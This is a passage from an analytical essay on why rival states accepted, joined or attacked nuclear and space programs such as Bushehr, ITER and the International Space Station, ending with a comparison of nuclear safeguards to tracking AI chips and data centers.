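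An attack on Bushehr would also endanger neighboring countries much more than an attack on an enrichment plant. A hit on the running reactor could release radioactive material over the Gulf, where several countries depend on desalinated seawater. Enrichment plants contain toxic uranium gas but none of the intensely radioactive products of a working reactor. Iraq bombed Bushehr several times between 1984 and 1988, when the plant was unfinished and had no fuel. Israel likewise wanted to hit Osirak before it started up. The danger of radiation probably protects a running reactor even from a rival that distrusts its owner, but it does not protect an enrichment plant.

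Russian workers may have added some protection. In June 2025 President Putin said that Israel had agreed to keep them safe. Foreign staff did not prevent the attack on Osirak, which killed a French technician, but France was less likely than Russia to respond with force.

The war of 2026 came much closer to Bushehr. American strikes on the surrounding province began in March, and in one attack a projectile hit the plant's fence and killed an Iranian employee, according to Telyashev (2026), writing for the Russian state outlet Vesti. Russia evacuated many of its specialists. In July, an Iranian agency reported that another American strike in the province had left the plant undamaged, according to RT's *NourNews* (2026). When five of the Russian specialists returned in August, the number on site rose to only 25, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom staff begin returning to Iran's Bushehr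 nuclear plant* (2026). The reactor survived with few Russians there, so a large foreign workforce was probably not essential to its protection. But Russia still had a stake in the plant, which may have made the attackers reluctant to destroy it.

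## Why did Washington and Moscow build a fusion reactor and a space station together?

In most of the cases so far, the rival stayed outside the program it feared. Washington and Moscow, however, became partners in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that seven members are building in southern France, and in the International Space Station, which has had people aboard since November 2000. Russia stayed in both after annexing Crimea in 2014 and launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

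Both projects cost more than one government wanted to pay, and neither gave either side much to fear. Washington did worry that Russian engineers would sell missile technology abroad, and it used the space station partly to reward Moscow for limiting those sales, with mixed results.

### Why magnetic fusion was easy to share

In a fusion reaction, light atomic nuclei join and release energy. Reactor designers want to fuse deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, at about 100 million degrees Celsius. No solid container can withstand fuel that hot, so the main approach is to hold it in place with magnetic fields.

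American scientists studied magnetic fusion in secret from 1951. The government declassified the work in 1958 because fusion was proving difficult and its importance for national security seemed less immediate, according to *Starpower*, a 1987 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The countries involved also realized that their programs were about equally advanced, so none gave up a lead by publishing.

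A hydrogen bomb also uses fusion, but it starts the reaction by compressing the fuel with a fission explosion. A bomb designer can learn little about that process from a magnetic reactor. Another approach, inertial fusion, compresses tiny fuel pellets with lasers and is closer to the physics of a bomb. The United States kept much of the research on inertial fusion secret for decades longer than magnetic fusion research, and the U.S. Department of Energy (1998) described the nearly complete declassification of that work as recent.

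Magnetic fusion has some military value. Tritium increases the power of fission bombs, and neutrons from a working reactor could turn uranium-238 into plutonium. But a pure fusion reactor needs no uranium, so an inspector who found any there would have good reason to be suspicious.

Fusion power was also decades away. In 1987 OTA thought it would take at least 20 years to learn whether anyone should build a prototype commercial reactor. It did not expect fusion to supply much American electricity before the middle of the twenty-first century. Åberg (2021) argues in *The ways and means of ITER* that fusion suited diplomacy because governments could cooperate in a prestigious field "without short-term risks".

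The Soviet Union also had fusion expertise to offer. In 1968 its scientists announced that a ring-shaped magnetic device called a tokamak had produced much better results than other designs. A British team took its own instruments to Moscow and confirmed the results. Laboratories elsewhere then switched to the Soviet design, and sharing a design made a joint machine much more practical.

### From the Geneva summit to the 2006 agreement

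In 1973, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to cooperate on fusion (ITER, *40 years ago in Geneva*, 2025). A later project, INTOR, brought scientists to Vienna several times a year but never reached the design stage.

The idea came up again in November 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met for the first time, in Geneva. Scientists from both countries had lobbied for it, including Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist close to Gorbachev. According to ITER, the last of the thirteen points in the leaders' joint statement called for the "widest practicable development of international cooperation" in fusion.

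Money probably mattered as much as diplomacy. American spending on magnetic fusion had fallen in real terms since 1977. Porro's *Solitary fusion effort too costly, US told* reported that in 1987 officials told Congress that working alone was too expensive and that the program needed "an unprecedented degree of collaboration". Europe and Japan were planning their own large tokamaks. Åberg finds that many European scientists distrusted ITER as a political project of the superpowers and doubted it would ever happen.

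The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and Euratom began designing the reactor in 1988, and Russia replaced the Soviet Union after 1991. By 1998 the engineers had a design expected to cost roughly $10 billion. Congress had already cut the American fusion budget by about a third, and then ordered the United States to leave the project. The remaining parties made the reactor smaller, cutting its cost by about half, and approved a final design in 2001.

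The United States rejoined ITER in 2003, the year China and South Korea joined, and India followed in 2005. The American absence had caused a budget problem but no security crisis with Russia. If ITER had been holding back a dangerous Russian program, Congress would presumably have been more reluctant to pull the United States out.

The members then argued over the site. Russia and China sided with Europe, which wanted the reactor in Cadarache, France, while the United States and South Korea backed Rokkasho, Japan, according to Physics Today's *Deal puts ITER in Europe, compensates Japan* (2005). Many Europeans suspected that Washington backed Rokkasho to punish France for opposing the war in Iraq.

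Japan dropped its bid to host ITER in June 2005 in return for compensation. It would supply about a fifth of the staff while paying about a tenth of the cost, its companies would make some of Europe's share of the parts, and Europe would help pay for fusion research in Japan. A Japanese diplomat became ITER's first head. Europe also had to settle a rival bid from Spain, which received the Barcelona office that manages Europe's contribution.

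### Contributions in kind

The members signed the ITER agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006, and it took effect the following year. Europe pays 5/11 of the construction cost, about 45 percent. China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay 1/11 each, about 9 percent.

Members contribute mostly in kind, by making parts of the reactor at home and shipping them to France. Åberg estimates that these contributions account for 85 to 90 percent of the project's funds, a very high share for a scientific project of this size. A member gets credit for each part's agreed value, whatever the part costs to make. A government therefore spends most of its contribution on its own companies, which learn how to build a piece of a fusion reactor.

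Every member wanted to learn the important skills, so the negotiators often gave the same job to several members. Russia and China make the same kind of magnet coil. Europe and South Korea divided the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the fuel and serve as the first safety barrier. Akko Maas, an ITER manager whom Åberg interviewed, said any engineer would advise having one company make the whole vessel. In 2022 ITER reported defects in sectors that had already arrived, and the repairs contributed to a long delay.

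Members also have rights to what the others learn. The text attached to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) sets out three levels of access:

- If a member invents something while working on ITER, it must license the invention free of charge to the others for publicly funded fusion research.
- For commercial fusion, it must offer them a license on equal terms, but it can charge for it.
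- If it uses trade secrets it already had, it must let the ITER Organization use them to build and run the reactor. It only has to make its "best efforts" to license them to other members or sell them the finished part.

A member that joined late or had a weak program can therefore gain a great deal, but it doesn't get everything its partners know.

ITER's rules on peaceful use are brief. Members may use what they receive from ITER only for peaceful purposes and may not pass it to anyone for use in weapons. They may use technology they develop outside the project as they like. No member has to share anything that its own export-control laws forbid it to share. ITER has no inspectors of its own to enforce these rules, only a duty to consult and a policy set by its Council. Governments had fought hard over inspections at enrichment plants, so they would hardly have accepted so little here if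 they had feared ITER's technology.

The Council must be unanimous on the most important questions, including the total budget and new members. On most others it tries for consensus and, if that fails, uses votes weighted by contribution, as the satellite consortium Intelsat once did. A member other than Europe can announce its withdrawal once the agreement has been in force for ten years, but it still owes its full share of the construction cost. The agreement has no procedure for expelling a member.

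### ITER's delays and Russia's continued membership

In 2006 ITER's members hoped to start the reactor in about 2016. Under a plan its management presented in 2024, research will begin in 2034 and experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039. The reactor is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, but it will not generate electricity.

Construction has gone better recently. By July 2026 workers had installed six of the nine large modules that form the reactor's core, the sixth almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Europe's last vessel sector reached the site by October, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026).

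Nobody knows exactly what ITER costs, because members don't have to report what they spend on their parts. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* (Feore, 2026) reports that European auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion in October 2025, €4.2 billion more than before. An American official put the total at $65 billion in 2018, nearly three times ITER's own figure.

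After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukrainian scientists called for Russia to be removed from ITER. The physics laboratory CERN suspended Russia's observer status. But Jan Panek, a European Commission official, told the European Parliament that the ITER agreement gave members no way to exclude one another. According to Science|Business' *Russian participation in ITER nuclear fusion project ‘not an easy subject’* (2022), he thought some kind of sanction was possible, but it would need the support of governments such as China and India, which had not condemned the invasion.

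ITER also needed Russian parts. Russia supplies superconducting material for the magnets, a third of the devices that heat the fuel with microwaves, and the ring-shaped magnet for the top of the reactor. Euronews (2022) reported that sanctions kept Russian ships out of European ports, delaying that magnet's departure from May to November 2022. A Russian scientist at ITER said the reactor would not work without the magnet. He had an interest in stressing Russia's importance, but a replacement would have taken years, since the original took more than eight.

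ITER's head, Pietro Barabaschi, told Monocle that the war had changed nothing within the project, though sanctions paperwork had delayed shipments. According to Leave Russia's *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor*, the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, confirmed in July 2025 that Europe could not exclude Russia. Russia was still a member in September 2026, and Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) described continued reliance on Russian expertise and technology as a dilemma for the EU.

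Olena Lapenko of the Ukrainian research group DiXi argues that ITER has become a sanctions exception that gives Russia access to dual-use technology, according to European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026). Superconductors and precision manufacturing have military uses, but Russia itself brought much of this knowledge to the project, and the agreement lets other members withhold technology that their export laws cover. Her objection is stronger as a complaint about the prestige and contracts that Russia still gets.

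### Why the United States brought Russia into the space station

The space station began as an American Cold War project. Reagan announced it in January 1984, when the Soviet Union had already operated space stations. Europe, Japan and Canada agreed to join, and the planners later called it Freedom. By 1993 NASA had spent about $10 billion without launching any of it. That June the House of Representatives came within one vote of canceling the program.

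Russia had a working station, Mir, and decades of experience with long flights, but very little money. On 2 September 1993 Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, agreed to combine the two countries' space station plans. The United States would also pay Russia $400 million over four years, mainly for flights to Mir.

The Clinton administration told Congress that Russian equipment would save about $2 billion and get the station into orbit sooner. This proved too optimistic. The Russian government often failed to pay its own contractors, and Zvezda, the module with the first living quarters, arrived in July 2000, more than two years late. The promise still helped in 1993, because it gave members of Congress who disliked the old program a new reason to vote for the station.

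Washington also worried about what unemployed Russian rocket engineers would do. In late 1992 Russian security officials stopped several dozen missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. Work on the station gave engineers a reason to stay in Russia and gave their employers income they could lose by selling missile technology.

### Rocket engines for India

The first test of this approach was a January 1991 contract in which the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell India rocket engines that burned liquid hydrogen and oxygen, along with the technology to make them. The United States objected that the technology could help India build long-range missiles and that the sale broke the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict such exports. In May 1992, Washington imposed sanctions on Glavkosmos and India's space agency.

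India replied that these engines were poorly suited to weapons because crews had to load extremely cold fuel shortly before launch. The objection was reasonable, and India was already developing solid-fuel ballistic missiles, which can be kept ready for years. American officials may still have had reason to worry about the broader skills India would gain or the precedent for other Russian sales.

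In July 1993 Russia agreed to deliver finished engines to India but keep the manufacturing technology, and India eventually received seven. This was in effect a black-box arrangement, like the one URENCO later used for its centrifuges. On the day of the station agreement in September, Russia promised in writing to follow the missile-control rules. The timing makes it hard to doubt that the two deals were connected, although the threat of further sanctions also gave Russia a reason to accept the rules.

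The bargain slowed India but did not stop it. An Indian-built engine of this kind first put a satellite into orbit in January 2014, more than twenty years after the original contract.

The results were worse with Iran. Russian companies and institutes continued to help its missile program during the 1990s, while the Russian space agency was taking American money. In 2000 Congress passed a law that restricted NASA's payments to Russia for the station unless the President certified that Russia was working to prevent such help. In 2005 Congress had to make an exception so that NASA could buy seats on Russian spacecraft. The station was meant to give Washington influence over Moscow, but by then the United States depended too much on Russia to use that influence.

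### Who depended on whom

The two sides built connected space station segments that could not easily operate separately. The station orbits at about 400 kilometers, where drag from the thin air constantly lowers it, so it needs repeated boosts.

| Function | American contribution | Russian contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Large solar arrays, which also supply part of the Russian segment's power | Smaller arrays on the Russian modules |
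| Raising the orbit | The Space Shuttle until 2011; some help from cargo ships since | Engines on Zvezda and on Progress cargo ships |
| Pointing the station | Gyroscopes, which need no fuel | Thrusters, when the gyroscopes reach their limit |
| Carrying crews | The Shuttle until 2011; SpaceX capsules since 2020 | Soyuz throughout |

This technical interdependence grew partly by accident. NASA had intended to fly its own astronauts, but it grounded the Shuttle for more than two years after the *Columbia* accident of 2003 and retired it in 2011. For the next nine years, every American who went to the station flew on a Soyuz, at a price that rose to about $90 million a seat.

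The space station's legal terms are much looser than ITER's. Under the agreement that fifteen governments signed in January 1998, a partner can leave on one year's notice. Each partner keeps ownership of its modules and decides whether a planned use of them is peaceful. Before Russia joined, the United States had insisted, over its allies' objections, that its Defense Department be allowed to use the station. Russia accepted the same rule, so neither side could veto the other's experiments by calling them military.

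Physical dependence on one another kept the partners together more than these terms did. If Russia had left, the others would have lost their main way of keeping the station in orbit. The Russian segment could not have done much without American electricity and communications, and Russia had no other station for its cosmonauts after it brought Mir down in 2001.

### Cooperation after 2014 and 2022

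In April 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government but exempted the station. Dmitry Rogozin, the Russian deputy prime minister responsible for space, suggested that the Americans could reach the station with a trampoline. He also said Russia would not stay beyond 2020. The next year, Russia agreed to stay until 2024.

Much the same happened after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Rogozin, by then the head of the space agency Roscosmos, asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. In July the government dismissed him, and his successor announced that Russia would leave the station "after 2024". But that same month NASA and Roscosmos agreed to fly Russians on American capsules and Americans on Soyuz, without payment.

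The exchange of seats keeps at least one American and one Russian aboard if either country's spacecraft has to stop flying, so each segment has somebody trained to run it. In August 2026 NASA's station manager, Dana Weigel, said she wanted to extend the arrangement by a year or eighteen months, Revtov (2026) reported in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*. The agencies extended it in November, and a NASA spokesman said this was to keep the station operating safely, according to the Russian newspaper AiF (2026).

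In July 2026 Roscosmos announced that the two countries would run the station together through 2030, two years longer than its head had said a year earlier. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026), they have also worked out a joint program for winding down flights at the end of 2030. Air leaks aboard the station were straining relations at the time.

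In March 2022 the European Space Agency suspended ExoMars, a joint mission with Russia to land a rover on Mars, even though Russia had already built the lander and the launch was only six months away. Europe lost years and had to pay for a new lander. But the rover could wait in storage, while the space station had a crew aboard and constantly needed fuel. Dependence seems to preserve a partnership best when ending it would immediately harm both sides.

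The United States also depends less on Russia than it once did. SpaceX carries NASA's crews, American cargo ships have raised the station's orbit, and NASA has ordered an American vehicle to bring the station down safely. The partnership has continued anyway, but replacing Russia's remaining work for a few years would cost more than keeping Russia in.

### China's exclusion and its own station

The United States treated China differently. In April 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China unless a law specifically allowed it. Congress has renewed the rule, known as the Wolf Amendment after its sponsor, Representative Frank Wolf, every year. Later versions allow exceptions if NASA and the FBI certify that a project would not leak sensitive technology or involve officials responsible for human rights abuses. Wolf objected to Chinese espionage and repression,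 and to the Chinese military's role in running the country's space program.

China launched a small test station, Tiangong-1, five months after the Wolf Amendment passed. It launched the first module of a permanent station in April 2021 and completed the basic structure in late 2022. Critics of the amendment often argue that excluding China produced this rival program.

The dates don't support the strongest version of that argument. In September 1992, almost nineteen years before the amendment, China's leaders approved a plan whose final stage was a space station. Russia sold China spacesuit, docking and life-support technology in the 1990s, while it was joining the American-led station, and China put its first astronaut into orbit in 2003. China therefore already had technology and experience to build on when the American ban came.

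The argument is more convincing if it claims only that a place on the International Space Station might have made a separate Chinese station seem less urgent. American opposition had kept China out long before 2011, and in 2007 a Chinese official said publicly that his country hoped to join. Membership would also have shown the other partners more of what China could do. Exclusion did not keep China from building a station, though it may have made the work slower and more expensive.

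China has been a member of ITER since 2003, which makes the project a useful comparison with the space station. China receives the same licenses as the United States and makes some of the same parts as Russia. It has also built a large national fusion program, with its own superconducting tokamak since 2006 and a bigger one under construction. Membership in ITER did not persuade China to give up its own machines, so a seat on the space station might not have persuaded it to give up its own station. The two American policies seem to depend more on each technology's military value than on who the partner is, since rockets and satellites can serve an army now and magnetic fusion cannot.

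### What the superpowers would not share

The ITER proposal came from the Geneva summit, where Reagan and Gorbachev also argued over the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for defenses against nuclear missiles that Reagan had announced in 1983. Unlike the fusion project, it worried Soviet leaders, who feared that a working shield would let the United States attack without risking retaliation. At Geneva, and again in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan offered to share the technology once it was ready.

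Gorbachev did not take Reagan's offer to share missile defense technology seriously. He pointed out at Reykjavik that the Americans would not even share milking machines. American export controls gave him good reason to doubt the offer, and a later president could have withdrawn it just when the defenses began to work. Moscow wanted limits on testing instead, which Reagan refused. The two leaders could agree to share fusion research because neither would have to trust the other with anything important for decades.

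The space station partnership began at an unusually easy time for cooperation. In 1993 Russia was poor, its government wanted good relations with the West, and few Americans still saw it as an enemy. The station's later survival is better evidence of how hostile governments cooperate, but it suggests only that they can maintain a project they have already built. Washington and Moscow have not begun another project on that scale since 2022. In 2021 Russia had already chosen China as its partner for a planned moon base, after declining a role in the American lunar program that it considered too small.

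## Which conditions explain why some programs were accepted?

Washington and Moscow share a fusion reactor that has no inspectors of its own, while Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor where inspectors had found nothing wrong. Outside inspection therefore cannot be the whole reason why rivals accept some programs and obstruct others. Seven conditions could plausibly have made the difference:

- The program depends on a physical bottleneck, such as enriched uranium, that outsiders can count.
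- A visible line separates permitted activity from forbidden activity.
- Somebody the rival trusts checks the program.
- The two sides' gains and concessions arrive together.
- The rival would still be tolerably safe if the deal collapsed.
- The arrangement keeps sensitive know-how from spreading.
- The technology has little military value at the time.

| Program (rival) | Rival's response | Countable bottleneck | Visible line | Trusted checks | Gains together | Safe after collapse | Know-how contained | Low military value |
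|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (Soviet Union) | Refused | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Euratom (Soviet Union) | Protested, then approved with IAEA checks | Yes | Partly | Yes, after 1968 deal | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| NATO missile fleet (Soviet Union) | Opposed | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| American weapons in Europe (Soviet Union) | Tolerated | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
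| URENCO (Soviet Union) | Tolerated | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Osirak (Israel) | Attacked | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Disputed |
| Iran's enrichment, 2015 deal (United States) | Approved, then withdrew | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Iran's enrichment, 2015 deal (Israel) | Rejected, later attacked | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Bushehr (United States) | Approved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
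| Fuel banks (states that fear new enrichment plants) | Approved | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| ITER (Washington and Moscow) | Joined | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Space station (Washington and Moscow) | Joined | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |

The entries are judgments from the rival's point of view, so the same program can have different entries for different rivals. For example, the IAEA's inspections of Iran's enrichment plants under the 2015 deal satisfied the American government of the time but not the Israeli government.

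### Three kinds of failure

Iraq and Iran show that safeguards do not protect a program from a rival that expects inspectors to notice too little or too late. International law adds little protection. Castelli, in *Europe, Nuclear Risks, and the Politics of Restraint*, counts attacks on nuclear facilities among the "gravest yet least regulated dangers" in international security.

The Israeli government publicly explained its distrust of the inspectors, so there is no need to infer that distrust from the bombing itself, which would be circular. The Euratom dispute is better evidence that trusted checks matter, because Moscow demanded IAEA inspection more than a year before it accepted the final wording.

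Inspection can also benefit the country that admits the inspectors. *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe's study of how technology affects arms control, cites American records of talks with West Germany in 1967. West German officials feared industrial espionage, but they recognized that inspection would let Moscow confirm that their country had no secret bomb program, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

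Sharing a program can alarm a rival. Moscow opposed letting West Germany own part of the NATO missile fleet but tolerated the American weapons already in Europe, although both had high military value and neither had outside inspectors.

The order of concessions in the Baruch Plan favored the United States, although the plan sounded fair because it offered the Soviet Union a place inside the program.

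### Which conditions look necessary

The condition that comes closest to being necessary is that the rival would still be in a tolerable position if the arrangement collapsed. This held in every case where the rival accepted the program, but not in the Baruch Plan or either Israeli case. In 1946, accepting the Baruch Plan would have meant opening Soviet territory to the only country with atomic bombs. By 1968, the Soviet Union had a large arsenal and could have survived a broken promise by West Germany.

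This condition was not enough by itself, because Moscow had much the same protection when it opposed the NATO fleet. It also partly measures the rival's strength, since a strong state may tolerate a program simply because it expects it can deal with the program later.

Programs seem to have needed either trusted checks or low military value to be accepted. The United States approved Iran's enrichment only with close inspection, while ITER and the space station, which had little military value, went ahead without any. The American weapons in Europe met neither condition, but Moscow never approved them in writing.

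A formal model by Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, helps to explain the substitution. In the model, a state that has promised not to arm can cheat in secret. If it has not admitted inspectors, a workable deal requires:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here k is the cost of one period of cheating, and λ is the chance that the cheating succeeds in that period. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than if the other side caught and punished it. τ is the chance of catching an attempt that has not yet succeeded, S is the benefit that the deal creates for the two sides together, and δ discounts future payoffs. The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

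Suppose, with invented numbers, that δ is close to 1, λ is 0.1, k is 0.5, S is 10 and G is 40. The deal can work only if the rival would catch at least 28 percent of unfinished attempts. If the weapon is worth half as much to the cheater (G is 20), the minimum falls to about 6 percent.

Inspections raise the chance of catching violations, but they can also help an attacker, as Moscow feared in 1946. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. As a result, the inspections never convinced the world that his weapons programs had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war.

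Rivals can check a program more easily, sometimes without any inspectors, if it has a bottleneck they can count. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which spies could count. But every nuclear program in the table had such a bottleneck, including the ones that rivals refused or attacked, so the bottleneck probably helped negotiators write an agreement but didn't make the rival want one.

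A clear line between permitted and prohibited activity also helped, though nuclear negotiators mostly had to draw it themselves. Vaynman and Volpe classify civilian and military uses of nuclear technology as hard to tell apart. A limit such as 3.67 percent enrichment gave inspectors a definite figure to check. States could accept close inspection of nuclear sites because these sites are separate from the rest of the military and reveal little about it.

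Simultaneous gains for both sides seem to matter most for formal agreements. The superpowers reached one in 1966, when Washington gave up the fleet and Moscow dropped its wider demands. Rival states can tolerate a program without a bargain, as they did with URENCO.

Limiting the spread of know-how does not explain why some programs were accepted. Moscow tolerated URENCO even though it spread centrifuge skills among its partners, and ITER's members share knowledge deliberately. A. Q. Khan's leak of centrifuge designs did matter later, but more to Iran's rivals than to Moscow.

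### The case that interests came first

All seven conditions except low military value depend at least partly on how negotiators design an arrangement, so good design may explain why some programs were accepted. A competing explanation is that rivals reached agreement when they already wanted the same thing, and institutions only formalized their agreement.

The NPT is the usual example. In a 2015 article, Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers colluded to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that they had to coerce some countries but could manage this only if most others complied voluntarily as part of a wider bargain. Coe and Vaynman find support for this in data on how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join the treaty or comply with it.

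Historians disagree about why the superpowers had this interest. Maddux (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, reports that the article under review points to French policy toward NATO and the split between the Soviet Union and China. Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fear of West Germany and to when the superpowers became able to destroy each other. In both accounts, the shared interest came before the treaty. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that superpower cooperation supported the whole system and that growing competition now erodes it.

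The 2015 Iran deal is a more direct test, because three governments judged the same terms. The Obama administration approved them, while the Trump administration and the Israeli government rejected them.

The Soviet space station Mir and the American Space Shuttle provide a similar comparison. Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1982 CIA assessment that Mir, which was still being planned, would give the Soviet military cover for research on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet officials feared that the Shuttle could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. In 1995 the Shuttle began docking with Mir. By then the two governments were less afraid of each other, although neither spacecraft had become less capable. The table's entry for low military value therefore partly reflects who owned the technology.

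Good relations can also end while the design stays the same. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia halted American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. It gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason. Both governments still said they would keep to the treaty's weapons limits, so they seem to have wanted those limits even after inspections stopped.

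The superpowers limited their long-range missiles, so the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) is too sweeping when it doubts that hostile states will ever limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals.

### The case that design mattered

The missile limits are also the best evidence that design helps explain acceptance. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on long-range missiles. At the time, they were failing to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons, although both recognized that a race to build them could increase the risk of war.

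Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to verification. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators often asked to include the Shuttle among the banned systems, and the Americans struggled to offer a way to verify that they would never use it as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to check compliance with a ban could reveal American secrets.

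Missiles once posed the same problem because they were hard to distinguish from space rockets. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos and space rockets looked quite different, so the Americans stopped asking for inspections. Other scholars attribute this change more to better spy satellites.

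Vaynman and Volpe tested this argument on 24 weapons technologies. Agreements were rarest where civilian and military uses looked alike and the technology was widespread in the economy or the armed forces. The one exception was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Wasil and colleagues note that the Soviet Union secretly violated it until defectors exposed the program. Besides the technology itself, negotiators' disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls were obstacles to inspections under the convention, according to commentary in War on the Rocks.

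These cases suggest that a shared interest may not lead to agreement if the parties have no workable way to check each other. They do not show that design can create that interest. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats design as the superpowers' tool, arguing that they could combine threats and bribes to persuade other countries to comply.

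Two other studies suggest that neither explanation is complete. Kaplow (2014) observes that compliance varies even when an institution's design stays the same, and finds in data on nuclear violations that the institution's track record affects whether countries comply later. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that rivals often do not know each other's interests. A government that is sure its rival will cheat will not sign an agreement, but political upheaval in the rival country can create enough doubt to make a closely monitored agreement worth the risk. This theory fits the timing of the ITER proposal in 1985 and the space station agreement in 1993, though neither project had the close monitoring it predicts.

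On balance, interests probably decide whether rivals negotiate seriously, while the available means of checking limit what they can agree on.

### Sharing nuclear safety technology

Rivals sometimes help each other make weapons safer even when they would never share the weapons themselves. A 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding, summarized by Hatz, examined successful and failed American attempts to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides were especially important. Sharing a complex safety system requires close technical cooperation, which risks revealing sensitive information about each side's weapons.

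American weapons scientists worked with Chinese colleagues from 1994 to 1999 and with Russian ones from 1994 to 2005, partly on storing and monitoring bomb material. They reduced the risk of leaks by agreeing on security rules in advance and discussing general methods instead of specific designs. The Chinese exchange ended the same year that the Cox Report, written by a congressional committee, accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets. All three countries had an interest in preventing theft and accidents, but that interest did not guarantee the trust the work required.

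### How far the evidence goes

Twelve outcomes are too few to separate the effects of seven conditions, especially because the conditions tend to be present or absent together. The Baruch Plan lacked five of them, so nobody can tell from that case which of the five mattered most.

The programs are also famous, and people remember dramatic successes and failures better than quiet arrangements. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. *Dual Use Deception* reduces the bias toward famous cases by covering every technology that meets its definition of a weapon. But it looks for negotiated agreements, so it would miss a case like Moscow's toleration of URENCO.

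Most of the surviving evidence about Soviet motives comes from American files, later memoirs and a few Soviet cables. Vaynman notes that precise accounts of what Soviet leaders thought are scarce even for the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. There is almost no evidence about Soviet motives in the case of URENCO.

Euratom and URENCO also provide little evidence about bringing rivals into a program, because their partners were allies. The table contains no case of a rival joining a program it still considered a serious military threat.

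## Which features of nuclear technology does AI lack?

Most of the nuclear arrangements relied on physical facts about uranium. Inspectors could weigh it, negotiators could cap its enrichment, and a country that stole a centrifuge design still had to build the plant. Some of these facts have no close equivalent in AI. But nuclear technology was also hard to inspect and to keep secret, so the two technologies are sometimes more alike than they seem.

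### Chips as a bottleneck

Euratom's ownership rules, IAEA safeguards and the fuel banks all worked by tracking uranium and plutonium. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, because developers train each frontier model on thousands of them.

AI chips come from fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters jointly control, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Ownership is also concentrated. The United States has about three-quarters of the total computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China has about 15 percent, according to figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

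Chips are much harder to account for than nuclear material. Sastry and colleagues point out, in a study that Hatz reviews, that chips give off no radiation, which makes hidden ones harder to detect. Uranium that goes missing from an enrichment plant leaves a gap in the accounts, but chips don't get used up, so one that trained a forbidden model last month looks the same as one that ran a customer service chatbot. A rival that counts a state's chips can learn how much computing the state could do, but not what it used them for.

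Governments also lose track of chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department broke up a network that had used falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. At a rough price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. If each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would need about four months for a training run the size of GPT-4's, which Belfield puts at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about nineteen months.

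The best reply to these worries is that the largest AI projects are easier to see than a secret enrichment plant. The centrifuge plant that Union Carbide described in 1960 would have drawn about four megawatts. Belfield expects a data center for the biggest training run possible by 2030 to draw five gigawatts, which is more than a thousand times as much and too much to hide in a modest-sized building.

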